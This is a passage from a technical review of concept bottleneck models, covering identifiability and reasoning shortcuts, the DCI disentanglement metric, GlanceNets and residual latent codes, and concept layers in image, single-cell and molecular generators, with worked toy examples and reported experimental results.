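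A decoder can reconstruct the images only if different combinations have different codes. This leaves $4!=24$ one-to-one relabellings, and a flexible decoder works equally well with all of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) makes the general point that perfect reconstruction prevents two concept combinations from sharing a code but does not determine which code each one gets.

In each of the 24 relabellings, each dimension splits the four combinations into two pairs. The only three possible splits are by shape, by colour, and by whether the image is a red square or blue circle. The two dimensions must use different splits, which gives $3\times2=6$ ordered choices, and each dimension can run in either direction, which gives $6\times4=24$ relabellings. Only two of the six choices use just shape and colour, so $2\times4=8$ relabellings keep the concepts separate. The other 16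 use the third split for one dimension.

| Requirement | Mappings that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 256 |
| Perfect reconstruction | 24 |
| One concept in each dimension | 8 |
| Correct concept labels for all four combinations | 1 |

All eight codes are aligned, but only one has shape and colour in the intended order and both scales in the intended direction. Choosing it requires labels. If the code is known to be one of the eight, labelled images of two combinations that differ in one concept are enough. If all 24 codes are still possible, three combinations are needed. The saving grows quickly with the number of concepts. With ten yes-or-no concepts, matching an arbitrary one-to-one code may take up to $2^{10}=1{,}024$ examples, whereas *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* puts the requirement for an aligned code at roughly one intervention per concept.

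### Correct answers from unintended concepts

A representation is identifiable if every best solution to the training problem produces the same codes, up to stated changes such as order and sign. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies when this holds for models that learn both their concepts and their label predictor, with or without concept annotations. It builds on the counting method of *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023), which assumed that the rule from concepts to labels was known.

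They say a model has the intended semantics if its concepts match the true ones up to reordering and a one-to-one change of each concept's values, and its label predictor undoes both. This is slightly weaker than alignment, because the scrambled position code would qualify. A label predictor can unscramble that code, though a person would struggle to. A model that predicts every training label correctly but lacks the intended semantics has learned a joint reasoning shortcut.

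Their formulas apply to the toy world. Suppose the label is "yes" for red squares and blue circles. If the label predictor is fixed to this rule, two codes give the correct label for each combination, so $2^4=16$ mappings fit the data and 15 of them are unintended. If the label predictor is also learned, 168 pairs of mapping and predictor fit the data, and 160 of them lack the intended semantics.

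Requiring perfect reconstruction as well as the fixed rule leaves four mappings, one of which swaps shape and colour. The rule treats the two concepts alike, so the labels can't reveal the swap. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces unintended mappings to symmetries of this kind. It also proves that deciding whether a task is free of unintended mappings is coNP-complete, so the check can become impractical as the number of concepts grows.

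The main theorem of Bortolotti and colleagues is that if no joint shortcut exists among deterministic mappings, every model that fits the labels perfectly has the intended semantics. It rests on three assumptions:

- The image determines the true concepts.
- The concepts determine the label.
- The label predictor gains nothing when the encoder spreads probability over several concept combinations.

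The second excludes incomplete concept sets, and the third excludes predictors that use intermediate probabilities, as in the example of one leaked bit. The theorem therefore does not cover the cases where leakage is most useful to a model.

The experiments used pairs of handwritten digits. When the task was to give the sum, which has no shortcuts, a bottleneck trained without concept labels reached an F1 score of 0.98 for the sums and 0.99 for the digits. When the task was only to say whether the sum was odd, it scored 0.90 for the answers and 0.09 for the digits. A model can solve the second task by recording only whether each digit is odd. Even a model given the correct rule scored only 0.43 for the digits. Adding a reconstruction penalty did not improve the concepts, although in theory it should stop different digits from sharing a code.

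In a harder version, the training pairs never had an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can then succeed in training by subtracting the second digit's parity from the first's, a rule that fails on the missing pairs. On those pairs, the bottleneck scored 0.01 without concept labels and 0.40 with all the concept labels. It reached 0.97 only when the label predictor also learned from true concept values. Correct concept labels can give the codes the right meanings, but the label predictor may still use those codes incorrectly.

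### The DCI score

Researchers can use annotated test images to estimate how close a code is to alignment. The most common tool is DCI, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018). It measures disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. Disentanglement is high when each latent dimension helps to predict only one factor, completeness is high when each factor can be predicted from only one dimension, and informativeness is high when the predictions are accurate.

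To compute the disentanglement score, fit a regression that predicts the $K$ factors from the code. Let $R_{ij}\ge0$ be the importance of dimension $i$ for predicting factor $j$, such as the absolute value of a regression weight. Dividing by the total for that dimension gives shares that add up to 1:

$$P_{ij}=\frac{R_{ij}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_{ik}}.$$

The entropy of these shares measures how widely the dimension's importance is spread. Dividing it by its maximum, $\log_2K$ bits, puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtracting from 1 makes high scores good:

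$$D_i=1-\frac{-\sum_{j}P_{ij}\log_2P_{ij}}{\log_2K}.$$

With two factors, shares of 0.9 and 0.1 have a normalised entropy of 0.47, so the score is about 0.53. Shares of 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of 0. The overall score averages the scores of all dimensions, weighted by each dimension's total importance.

Marconato and colleagues used this score, with a linear regression, to measure alignment. However, the formula in the main text of their GlanceNets paper gives the average entropy without subtracting it from 1, so a perfect code would get 0. It also divides each weight by the total for its factor instead of the total for its dimension. As printed, the formula would penalise a model for having two codes for one concept, which their definition allows. The appendix has the usual form, and they computed the scores with a standard software library, so the misprint probably did not affect their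 results.

A code can get a perfect score even if its dimensions have the wrong names. Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) proved in *DCI-ES* that a code with as many dimensions as there are factors matches those factors up to order and sign if it scores perfectly on all three criteria using a linear regression. In the counting example, all eight aligned relabellings would therefore score the same. The rotated code gets 0 for disentanglement even though a linear regression recovers both factors from it perfectly. That score is right if the factors are shade and position, but too harsh if they are two spatial axes.

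The entropy also penalises a dimension more for many small shares than for one large second share. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects that a dimension can represent one factor well and all the others equally poorly and still score low. Suppose there are ten factors and a dimension has a share of 0.55 for colour. If the remaining 0.45 is spread evenly over the other nine factors, the score is 0.27. If it all belongs to position, the score rises to 0.70, although the dimension then represents position almost as much as colour.

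The alignment score also depends on the type of regression. Linear regression can fit a curved but monotonic code poorly, even though the code is aligned. The scrambled position code can get a perfect score if the regression is flexible enough to decode it.

A linear regression can also miss leakage completely. The colour logit that stored position in its magnitude has no linear correlation with position across the dataset, because the opposite trends for red and blue images cancel out. The regression therefore gives the logit no weight for position, and the logit gets a perfect disentanglement score of 1 even though it leaks three bits of information about position.

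## Autoencoders with a latent space split into concepts and a remainder

A VAE's decoder has to rebuild the whole image, so the VAE cannot discard what the annotators left out, as a concept bottleneck can. If annotators label the toy images with shape and colour but not position, eight different images share each pair of labels. A decoder that receives only "red" and "square" cannot determine which of the eight to draw. If training penalises squared pixel errors, its best output is the average, a faint red square in each of the eight places. Bortolotti and colleagues note more generally that when an image also varies in style, the concepts alone cannot determine it, so the decoder needs extra variables.

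These extra variables form the residual code, the part of the latent code assigned to no named concept. In this example, it has to hold the three bits for position. Without a residual code, the encoder can improve the reconstruction by storing position in the colour code. Adding a decoder to a concept bottleneck can therefore cause leakage.

A residual code brings the opposite risk. If it has room for all five bits of a toy image, it can store shape and colour as well as position, and the decoder can then ignore the concept codes. Concept accuracy and reconstruction error would not reveal the problem, because the annotations still keep the concept codes accurate and the reconstructions still look right. It appears only when someone changes the colour code from red to blue and the decoder still draws a red square. The KL term discourages this duplication, since storing colour a second time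 adds at least 0.69 nats to it, but that is small compared with the reconstruction error of a photograph.

In *ConceptVAE*, Ciusdel, Serban and Passerini (2025) encode heart ultrasound images as discrete concepts and continuous "style" numbers. They note that the style numbers offer a more direct path from image to decoder, so the network could rely on them and work as a simple autoencoder. To reduce this risk, they also run the decoder during training with every style number set to zero and compare its output with a blurred copy of the image, so that the outlines in this second reconstruction can come only from the concepts.

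### The GlanceNet objective

Marconato and colleagues designed GlanceNets to learn aligned codes. A GlanceNet has one encoder, whose output splits into concept codes $z_C$ and a residual code $z_R$. The decoder receives both parts, but the label predictor receives only the concept codes. (Some other designs, such as *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, also pass the residual code to the label predictor.) For an image $x$ with label $y$, training maximises

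$$\mathcal L(x,y)=\mathbb E_{q_\phi(z|x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x|z)+\lambda\log p_W(y|z_C)\big]-\beta\,D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x)\,\|\,p(z|y)\big).$$

For images with concept annotations $c$, the training objective also subtracts $\gamma\,\Omega(z,c)$. Here $\Omega$ is the cross-entropy penalty that Locatello and colleagues used to train VAEs with few labels, but applied to the sampled concept codes instead of the encoder's means.

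The weights $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of the label, the prior and the annotations. The paper prints a plus sign before $\gamma$, but $\Omega$ is a loss and the objective is maximised, so the sign should be a minus.

In the toy world, the label is "yes" for red squares, and the annotations cover shape and colour. In an example training step, the image shows a red square in the fourth place.

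1. The encoder outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each dimension. For colour, let these be 1.5 and 0.5.
2. The reparameterisation trick draws a sample. If the noise is 0.4, the colour code is $1.5+0.5\times0.4=1.7$.
3. The decoder rebuilds the image from the sampled shape, colour and residual codes. The label predictor, a single linear layer whose scores a softmax function converts to probabilities, estimates the label from shape and colour alone.
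4. The KL term compares the encoder's output with the prior for "yes". If that prior has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 in the colour dimension, the charge is 0.44 nats.
5. The annotation term reads the colour code as a probability of red, $\sigma(1.7)=0.85$, and adds a loss of 0.17.
6. The optimiser adjusts the encoder, decoder, label predictor and priors together to improve the total.

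An image without annotations skips the fifth step. Predicting the label of a new image takes only the encoder's means and the label predictor.

A GlanceNet's prior has one learned Gaussian for each class, whose centre acts as a prototype of the class. This differs from the prior of a standard VAE, under which the KL term for the same colour code would be 1.44 nats. Averaged over the data, the GlanceNet's KL term equals $I(x;z\,|\,y)$ plus a penalty for any mismatch between the codes of a class and its Gaussian. It therefore penalizes what a code stores about the image beyond the label, while information about the label itself can go unpenalized. This makes classes easy to separate, but it also means that the KL term does not discourage task leakage. A code for "wing colour" could shift slightly with the species without increasing the KL term, provided that the species' Gaussian shifts with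 it.

### Alignment with few annotations

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with plain concept bottlenecks that had the same encoder, label predictor and number of latent dimensions. They used dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA, and annotated five different fractions of the training images, from 1% to 100%. On dSprites, a random linear rule over the continuous factors determined the label. On the other two datasets, the label was the group that a clustering algorithm assigned to the image, with ten groups for MPI3D and four for CelebA. For CelebA, they kept only the ten attributes that the plain bottleneck could learn well, such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling".

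GlanceNets had higher alignment scores, measured with the linear version of DCI, in 13 of the 15 cases. Their lead reached 15 percentage points on dSprites and was at least 8 on MPI3D. Annotating 1% of the images was enough for both models to be well aligned on these two datasets. On CelebA, GlanceNets led by almost 8 points with full annotation, but the two models were close at 10% and both did poorly at 1%. Label accuracy was similar in 14 of the 15 cases. *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* lists the need for a moderate number of annotations as one of the method's main downsides.

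These results provide little evidence about the split itself, because the models had no residual code. They had 7, 21 and 10 latent dimensions on the three datasets, as many as there were annotated factors. The higher alignment must have come from the decoder, the KL term and the class priors, whose effects Marconato and colleagues did not separate. They found that $\beta$ worked best at about 1, the value in a standard VAE, while $\gamma$ was 100 on dSprites and 7,000 on MPI3D. The annotations evidently produced much of the disentanglement that a large $\beta$ is meant to produce in an unsupervised model.

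A further experiment on CelebA did add residual dimensions. One model had 20 dimensions in total and another had 40, with ten annotated in each. Alignment of the ten concept codes improved, most in the larger model. That model also had a penalty on total correlation, so the extra dimensions may not explain all of its improvement. Still, one would expect alignment to improve if the residual code stores other details of the face so that the concept codes don't have to.

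GlanceNets and plain bottlenecks had nearly the same concept accuracy throughout, although their alignment differed. Marconato and colleagues varied one concept code at a time in the 40-dimensional model. Most of the attributes they tried changed as intended, but the decoder did not reproduce "hat" and "bald" faithfully. Either these attributes were too rare for the decoder to learn, or the decoder relied on the residual code for them.

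### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

GlanceNets add a separate defence against leakage. After training, the model checks each new input in two ways and rejects it if it fails either:

- The reconstruction error must be below a threshold.
- The code must lie close enough to the prototype of at least one class.

Marconato and colleagues set each threshold so that 95% of the training images pass it, which means at least 90% pass both. In a model trained only on the digits 4 and 5, a 3 fails because its code lies far from both prototypes, and an 8 fails because the decoder reconstructs it poorly.

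They tested this defence on the odd-or-even digit task described earlier. The GlanceNet had eight residual dimensions besides the two concept codes, so this experiment did use a split latent space. In the dSprites version, they trained the models on shapes near the centre of the image, annotated for shape, size and rotation, and then used the codes to classify shapes by position. Leakage here means $2\,|\text{accuracy}-\tfrac12|$, which is zero for guessing and 100% for perfect classification. They gave each rejected image a random label.

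| Model | Leakage, digits | Leakage, dSprites |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bottleneck | 28% | 80% |
| GlanceNet without rejection | 30% | 98% |
| GlanceNet | 2% | Negligible |

Without rejection, GlanceNets leaked at least as much as the plain bottleneck. The class priors did not reduce leakage on the digits either, since a version with a standard Gaussian prior leaked about as much. Marconato and colleagues conclude that alignment and disentanglement are not enough to prevent leakage and that the rejection step is critical.

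Rejection leaves the leaked information in the code. The GlanceNet rejected about 85% of the test digits, and a random label is right half the time. Even if the remaining 15% leaked as much as before, the score would fall from 30% to about 4.5%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from discarding the codes, regardless of what they contain. The GlanceNet's codes still leak by the definition given earlier, and another classifier trained on the stored codes could use that information.

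The argument for rejection is that a model should not interpret inputs unlike anything in its training data. This is reasonable for a hospital system that can pass an unusual scan to a radiologist. But rejection does not reduce leakage on familiar inputs, such as the knee X-rays in the one-concept test of Margeloiu and colleagues, because at least nine in ten of the training images pass both checks. It may also leave up to a tenth of ordinary images without an answer.

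The reconstruction check also depends on the decoder poorly reconstructing the inputs that the check is meant to catch. On dSprites, the check caught almost all the off-centre shapes because the decoder had only learned to draw shapes in the middle. With a decoder that generalised better, it would miss more of them.

### Priors that separate the two parts

The Conceptual VAE of Shaikh and colleagues also learns its priors, but has one for each concept value, such as "blue", rather than for each class. Colour, size, shape and position have one dimension each, and two "slack" dimensions hold the remaining variation. The model can encode colour with little penalty in the training loss only in the colour dimension, and only if the code agrees with the annotation, so these priors tie each code to its concept more directly than class priors do.

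The same Gaussians serve as a concept classifier. In one trained model, "blue" had a mean of −0.77 and "green" a mean of −0.08, both with a standard deviation of about 0.12. If the encoder gives an image a mean of −0.7 and the same spread as "blue", the KL divergence of that distribution is about 0.17 nats from "blue" and 14 from "green", so the model classifies the image as "blue". On simple drawings with three values per concept, the classifier was 97% to 100% accurate.

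The model can also learn from partial annotations. For a missing label, it replaces the single Gaussian with an equal mixture of the Gaussians for all three values. With only one of the four concepts labelled in each image, accuracy was still between 92% and 100%, though training was harder and took 12,000 images instead of 3,000.

The learned means for size were −0.93 for small, −0.20 for medium and 0.56 for large, which is the monotonic map that alignment requires for an ordered concept. The labels did not specify this order, and the means started from random values. The decoder probably helped produce the order, because shapes of similar size are easier to draw from neighbouring codes. The separation was incomplete. One slack dimension appeared to carry some information about size, and some concept information showed up in the encoder's standard deviations rather than its means.

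*Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) presents CLAP, a model that doesn't need concept annotations. CLAP splits the latent code into "core" features, whose distribution differs for each label, and "style" features, whose distribution is the same for all labels. In chest X-rays labelled by disease, for example, lung shape is a core feature and the characteristics of the scanner are style features. The core features must also be independent of one another given the label.

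These assumptions offer a way around the impossibility argument. Suppose two core features both have a variance of 1 among healthy patients, but variances of 1 and 4 among sick ones. Rotating them by 45 degrees leaves the new features independent among the healthy patients but gives them a covariance of $\tfrac12(4-1)=1.5$ among the sick. The rotated features violate the independence assumption, so we can use the labels to rule them out.

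CLAP uses two encoders that share a decoder. One takes the image and its label, which makes the core features identifiable, and the other takes only the image, so that it can be used for prediction. Taeb and colleagues prove that the model recovers the core features up to order and scale. The proof requires unlimited data and core features whose distribution changes enough from one label to another. It also assumes that a simple classifier on the true core features is as accurate as any classifier could be. In *CoLiDR*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) say that CLAP's features are unidentifiable because it has no concept annotations. The theorem shows that task labels can replace those annotations, but only under the assumptions above.

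On three datasets of rendered or photographed objects, CLAP predicted artificial labels with over 99% accuracy, and varying its core features changed properties such as shape and colour separately. It recovered these properties less well when each image had only one label. On chest X-rays with 14 disease labels, it separated heart shape from lung shape, while a comparison model changed both together. A person had to name these features by looking at the decoder's images, and the X-rays have no recorded factors to check the names against.

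CLAP also uses a sparsity penalty to keep the decoder from ignoring the concepts. The penalty makes each predictive feature affect the image as well as the label. When Taeb and colleagues removed the penalty, the model used some dimensions for prediction and others for reconstruction. The pictures people would use to name the predictive features then no longer showed what those features meant.

Splitting the latent space by relevance to the label may not separate what people can name from what they can't. In a task about disease, a patient's sex may be easy to name but count as style, and a core feature may have no everyday name.

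### Separation by layer or by capacity

GlanceNets are built on the assumption that each concept matches one generative factor. Sinha and colleagues object that this is often false for photographs. For example, "black hair" combines a colour with the presence of hair, and the same colour may also appear in a beard. If "black hair" and "blond hair" occupy separate dimensions, the code does not represent what two people with straight hair of different colours have in common.

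The CoLiDR model puts factors and concepts in different layers. A VAE first learns 64 or 512 unnamed factors, from which its decoder rebuilds the image. A small network then transforms each factor separately, and a linear layer combines the results into concepts, only some of which have annotations. The unannotated concepts can hold whatever the annotated ones leave out. A second set of networks converts all the concepts back into factors, and training penalizes any difference from the originals. Only the annotated concepts reach the label predictor.

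CoLiDR's label accuracy was within 1.4 percentage points of GlanceNets' on dSprites, Shapes3D, CelebA and AwA2. The clearest difference was on AwA2, where CoLiDR got 36% of the concepts wrong and GlanceNets 44%. A plain bottleneck did better than both, at 33%. Sinha and colleagues say this is because it can learn concepts without a disentanglement constraint, which they say also lets it pick up spurious correlations. They did not study leakage, which can occur in their design because the linear layer can add any factor to any concept. A penalty on the size of the transformed factors discourages this but doesn't target it specifically.

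Ciusdel and colleagues' ultrasound model, which is unrelated to the similarly named Conceptual VAE, instead limits what the concepts and the style can each store. It divides an image into a grid of 16 by 20 cells and assigns each cell one of 16 concepts (at most four bits) and eight style numbers. The concept at a given point of the heart must stay the same when the image is rotated, shifted or changed in contrast, so the style numbers have to store those changes. The model learned its concepts from 72,500 frames without concept labels. Ciusdel and colleagues then found that one concept marked pools of blood and others marked particular heart walls.

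One test of whether the decoder used the concepts was to set the style to zero and swap two concepts across an image. Two walls of the heart appeared to change places. In a search for matching points in other heart images, the concept probabilities alone reached an average precision of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for a standard self-supervised network. But two other concepts made only small changes to the shape of nearby structures, which is closer to the role of style. Blurring the target also limits what can count as a concept. A radiologist may have a name for a fine texture, but blurring removes it, so the model is unlikely to represent it as a concept.

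### Penalising dependence between the two parts

Another approach is to penalise statistical dependence between parts of the code directly. *Uncovering Semantic Selectivity of Latent Groups in Higher Visual Cortex* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to neural recordings from two macaques viewing pictures of objects. Its VAE reconstructs the neural activity rather than the pictures. The 24 latent dimensions form four groups of six. The first group is trained with labels for the object's rotation, the second with labels for its category, and the other two without labels. The penalty is the total correlation between groups rather than between single dimensions, so the dimensions within a group can depend on one another and together represent a property such as three-dimensional rotation.

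Even with its codes separated into groups, the full model explained 76.6% and 81.9% of the variance in the two animals' recordings, only slightly less than the 78.6% and 83.7% explained by a standard VAE. To see what each group represented, Wang and colleagues shifted its codes and used an image generator to produce matching pictures. Shifting the first group rotated the object without changing its category, and shifting the second could turn a face into a strawberry. Shifting the unlabelled groups altered details within a category.

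Even the rotation group was not fully aligned, since the same shift turned faces clockwise and cars anticlockwise. A person would need to know the category to predict the effect. In one unlabelled group, the same shift changed the gaze of a face and the texture of a strawberry. These findings rest on a few example pictures, but they illustrate that groups can be independent of each other even when their codes have no fixed meaning.

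A penalty also has to detect the kind of dependence present. *scCBGM* (2026) splits the code for a single cell's gene activity into concept codes for known factors, such as cell type and tissue, and a residual code for everything else, including the donor. Its decoder receives the concept codes again at later layers, which makes them harder to ignore. The model penalises the covariance between the concept and residual codes to keep them separate.

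In *When Covariance Is Not Enough*, Traeuble, de Brouwer and colleagues (2026) tested this penalty by changing a cell's tissue code to "ileum" (part of the small intestine) while keeping its residual code. The result should resemble ileum cells from the same donor. Their score divides the result's distance from that donor's real ileum cells by the distance between those cells and the pooled ileum cells of all training donors. A score below 1 means the result is closer to the donor's real ileum cells than the pooled cells are.

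The covariance penalty worked well in simulated data where the ileum shifted gene activity by the same amount in everyone, with scores of 0.06 to 0.09 for donors absent from training. In a second simulation, each donor had a characteristic pattern of activity that was three times as strong in the ileum, and the scores rose to between 1.09 and 1.30. For a single gene, such a pattern might be +1 or −1 outside the ileum, depending on the donor, and +3 or −3 inside it. The average is zero in both tissues, so the covariance with tissue is zero, but the tissue can still be identified from the size of the number. Adding a kernel-based penalty, which also detects nonlinear dependence, reduced the score to 0.15.

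They then used real cells from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, withholding all ileum cells of one stem-cell type and trying to produce them from rectal cells. With the covariance penalty at its lower weight, the concept had almost no effect on the decoder's output: changing the tissue code moved it by only 0.04 relative to the original reconstruction. Increasing the weight twentyfold raised this to 0.22 but left the score at 0.96. Adding the kernel penalty at the same high weight raised the change in output to 0.67 and lowered the score to 0.41.

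The comparison on real cells used three training runs and one cell type. The right weight for the combined penalty seems to depend on the data. A weight of 10 worked on the patients' cells, but a weight of 5 in the simulations made the edited cells unrealistic, with scores above 2.

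## Concept bottlenecks inside image, molecule and language generators

Many image generators have no encoder that maps an image to a latent code, so the split used in GlanceNets does not directly apply to them. To steer these generators by named concepts, researchers build a concept layer into them.

### A concept layer with a residual code

*Concept Bottleneck Generative Models* (Ismail, Adebayo and colleagues, 2024) added a concept bottleneck layer to VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs) and diffusion models. A GAN turns random numbers into an image in one pass and trains against a second network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. A diffusion model starts from noise and removes a little at each of many steps.

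The layer adapts the concept embedding model described earlier. Each of $k$ concepts has a vector $w_i$ that mixes its "present" and "absent" vectors according to the predicted probability $\hat c_i$. An extra network computes the residual code, a vector $w_{k+1}$ that has no concept attached. The rest of the generator receives all $k+1$ vectors, so a user can add a smile by setting $\hat c_i$ to 1 for "smiling" and rerunning the remaining layers.

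Training minimises three losses together:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{con}}+\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{orth}}.$$

The task loss is the generator's usual one, and the concept loss is the cross-entropy between $\hat c_i$ and the annotations. The orthogonality loss is meant to keep the residual code from repeating the concepts.

To measure steering, Ismail and colleagues trained concept classifiers that were at least 98% accurate on real images. For each concept, they collected 1,000 generated images in which the classifier did not detect it, switched the concept on, and counted how often the classifier then detected it. They compared the results with those of standard conditional generators, which take the desired concepts as an input or use them to guide generation. The table gives success rates in percent, first for the best conditional generator and then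 for the generator with a concept layer.

| Generator | CUB, 10 concepts | CelebA, 8 concepts | CelebA, 40 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN | 18.5 / 21.3 | 9.2 / 25.6 | 2.9 / 23.1 |
| Diffusion model | 2.7 / 14.8 | 7.2 / 13.8 | 5.4 / 12.6 |
| VAE | 1.2 / 10.7 | 5.9 / 16.3 | 5.3 / 15.5 |

The concept layer did better in every comparison, by margins from about 15% to almost ninefold, and its performance dropped only slightly when the number of concepts rose from 8 to 40. But the best model still failed in about three of four attempts. Ismail and colleagues also trained the layer with larger face images and with 155 concepts, but their evidence for steering in these settings is mainly example pictures.

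Concept bottleneck layers worked less well in diffusion models than in GANs. *Concept Bottleneck Diffusion for Steerable Generation* attributes this to diffusion models running their network at every denoising step, whereas a layer inside the network suits a generator that runs once. The paper instead represents the concepts as channels of the latent space where denoising takes place.

Removing the residual code from the GAN lowered its steering success from 25.6% to 16.5%. It also raised the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), to 44.1. Generators with the complete layer had FIDs between 8.2 and 9.3, about the same as generators without one. Steering probably suffered because the concept codes then had to encode the whole image, so changing one of them also changed many other parts of the image.

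### Why orthogonal codes can share information

For each image, the orthogonality loss averages the absolute cosine of the angle between the residual code and each concept's vector:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{orth}}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{|w_i\cdot w_{k+1}|}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_{k+1}\|}.$$

The loss is zero when the residual code is at right angles to every concept vector. In the toy world, let the colour vector be $(1,0)$ for red images and $(-1,0)$ for blue ones, and let the residual code be $(0,1)$ for red and $(0,-1)$ for blue. The two vectors are at right angles for every image, so the loss is zero, but the residual code still determines the colour exactly, and the two share one bit of information.

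The loss can also penalise codes that share no information. If both vectors are $(1,1)$ for every image, neither carries any information, yet their cosine is 1, the worst possible value. This happens because the cosine is computed for each image separately, while mutual information depends on how the vectors vary across images. The covariance penalty in *scCBGM* misses nonlinear dependence, but it would detect the dependence in the colour example, where the first number of one vector always equals the second number of the other.

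*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) uses the same three losses for a model of protein sequences and describes the orthogonality loss as a way to prevent unknown concepts from being mere transformations of known ones. The loss doesn't exclude all transformations, because rotating a concept's vector by 90 degrees gives a perfect score. But it does prevent the residual code from copying the vector directly, and removing it reduced the success rate of Ismail and colleagues' GAN to 19.9%.

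*Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) uses a penalty to push apart concept directions, the directions in a trained network's latent space along which a concept's presence increases. In CelebA, "smiling", "high cheekbones" and "mouth slightly open" often occur together, so their directions nearly coincide. If the penalty's weight is too large, the directions will probably become orthogonal but random, and no longer track the concepts.

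Ismail and colleagues name leakage as a limitation of their design. Their loss separates the concepts from the residual code but not from one another, and they suggest combining it with the alignment conditions of Marconato and colleagues.

### Adding concepts to a trained generator

*Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) avoids the compute needed to train a generator from scratch by freezing an existing one and inserting a small autoencoder between two of its stages. The autoencoder maps the generator's latent code to concept scores and a residual code of 40 unlabelled numbers, then maps both back to a latent code that the remaining stage turns into an image. A classifier labels the generated images, so nobody has to annotate them. Training also includes changing a concept and using additional losses to penalise the autoencoder if the change does not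 appear in the image.

The same work introduces a simpler tool, the concept controller. It is a network $\Omega$ that predicts concepts from the latent code $z$ and leaves the path from code to image unchanged. To steer, an optimiser looks for a small edit $\delta$ that makes the predictions match the desired concepts $c^*$:

$$z^*=z+\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal L_c\big(\Omega(z+\delta),c^*\big).$$

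The constraint limits the change in each number of the code to at most $\epsilon$. Suppose the logit for "smiling" is a weighted sum of three latent numbers, with weights 0.5, 2 and −1, and $\epsilon=0.5$. The edit that increases the logit most raises the first two numbers by 0.5 and lowers the last by 0.5, which adds $0.5\times3.5=1.75$. A logit of −1 becomes 0.75, and the predicted probability of smiling rises from 0.27 to 0.68. The first number changes as much as the others although it affects the logit least, and it may also control the hair.

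The steering score used in this work would not reveal such a side effect, because it measures only whether the requested attribute appears. The comparison with earlier work is also uncertain, since the researchers could not reproduce the results of Ismail and colleagues.

### Generating from concept energies

Information can bypass the concepts through the 40 unlabelled numbers. CoBELa, a design from the Korean research institute ETRI, removes these numbers. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2025) described its first version in *CoCo-Bot* in July. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) revised and renamed it in *EnCoBo* in September, emphasising that the design also has no decoder to map concepts back to a latent code.

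CoBELa assigns an energy to every latent code $v$ of a frozen image generator, and codes with lower energy are more probable. Each concept contributes its own energy $e_k$, and a user sets the weights $w_k$:

$$p(v)\propto\exp\Big(-\sum_k w_k\,e_k(v)\Big).$$

Adding energies multiplies probabilities, so the model favours codes that fit all the requested concepts. Suppose code A has energies of 1 for "smiling" and 1 for "makeup", while code B has 0 and 3. The totals are 2 and 3, so A is about 2.7 times as probable as B, even though B fits "smiling" better. To generate an image, the model starts from noise and repeatedly moves the code in the direction that lowers the total energy. Training matches these directions to those that lead from noisy codes back to real ones, and adds a loss for predicting the concepts.

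A weight of 1 activates a concept and a weight of −0.001 negates it. Negation is therefore a thousandth as strong as activation, and may do little more than remove the concept's influence. The printed formula computes each energy as the LogSumExp of the concept's logits (the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials). Logits of 3 for "present" and −3 for "absent" give the same energy as −3 and 3, so the formula does not show how a positive weight selects "present".

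In a test with eight face concepts and 5,000 generated images, CoBELa had a concept accuracy of 75.7% and an FID of 9.74, compared with 74.4% and 9.77 for the post-hoc autoencoder. These differences are small, and Kim and colleagues give no margin of error. They report no evidence of leakage, but they base this on edited images and did not measure it.

Even without a residual code, a generator can use information beyond its named concepts. Eight yes-or-no concepts distinguish at most 256 kinds of face, but the generated faces vary in far more ways. The extra variation must come from the random starting noise and from the energies, which depend on the whole latent code. Because the energy named "smiling" also has to help produce realistic faces, it can respond to hair or background too.

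### Steering molecules by their parts

Concepts are easier to check in chemistry because software can determine whether a molecule contains a given substructure. *Interpretable and Steerable Molecular Graph Generation using Concept Bottlenecks* (Balaji, Kumar and Varshney, October 2026) uses such checks to test both a built-in concept layer and a concept controller. Its generator is a VAE that outputs a molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds. It was trained on QM9, a collection of about 134,000 organic molecules with up to nine atoms besides hydrogen.

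The experiments used sets of 10 and 35 substructures, chosen to be neither very rare nor very common and, in some sets, also uncorrelated. The concept layer made the generated molecules more like real ones, lowering the Fréchet ChemNet distance, the chemical counterpart of FID, from 6.60 to between 4.49 and 6.14. The share of chemically valid molecules changed little, from 74% to between 69% and 74%.

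Steering was less successful. Switching on one concept can specify an impossible molecule, such as one with a four-membered ring but no ring. Balaji and colleagues therefore tried a second method, which steers towards the combination of concepts in the training data that includes the target and differs least from the current molecule's. The table shows how often, in percent, the target substructure appeared with a conditional VAE, the concept layer and the controller, counting invalid molecules as failures.

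| Concept set | One concept: conditional / layer / controller | Nearest combination: conditional / layer / controller |
|---|---|---|
| 10, balanced | 16.1 / 32.0 / 18.8 | 18.5 / 35.9 / 9.0 |
| 10, uncorrelated | 25.1 / 32.5 / 20.0 | 24.3 / 33.8 / 8.8 |
| 35, balanced | 15.4 / 17.8 / 19.0 | 24.7 / 31.5 / 9.2 |
| 35, uncorrelated | 15.1 / 13.5 / 13.3 | 18.9 / 25.1 / 5.2 |

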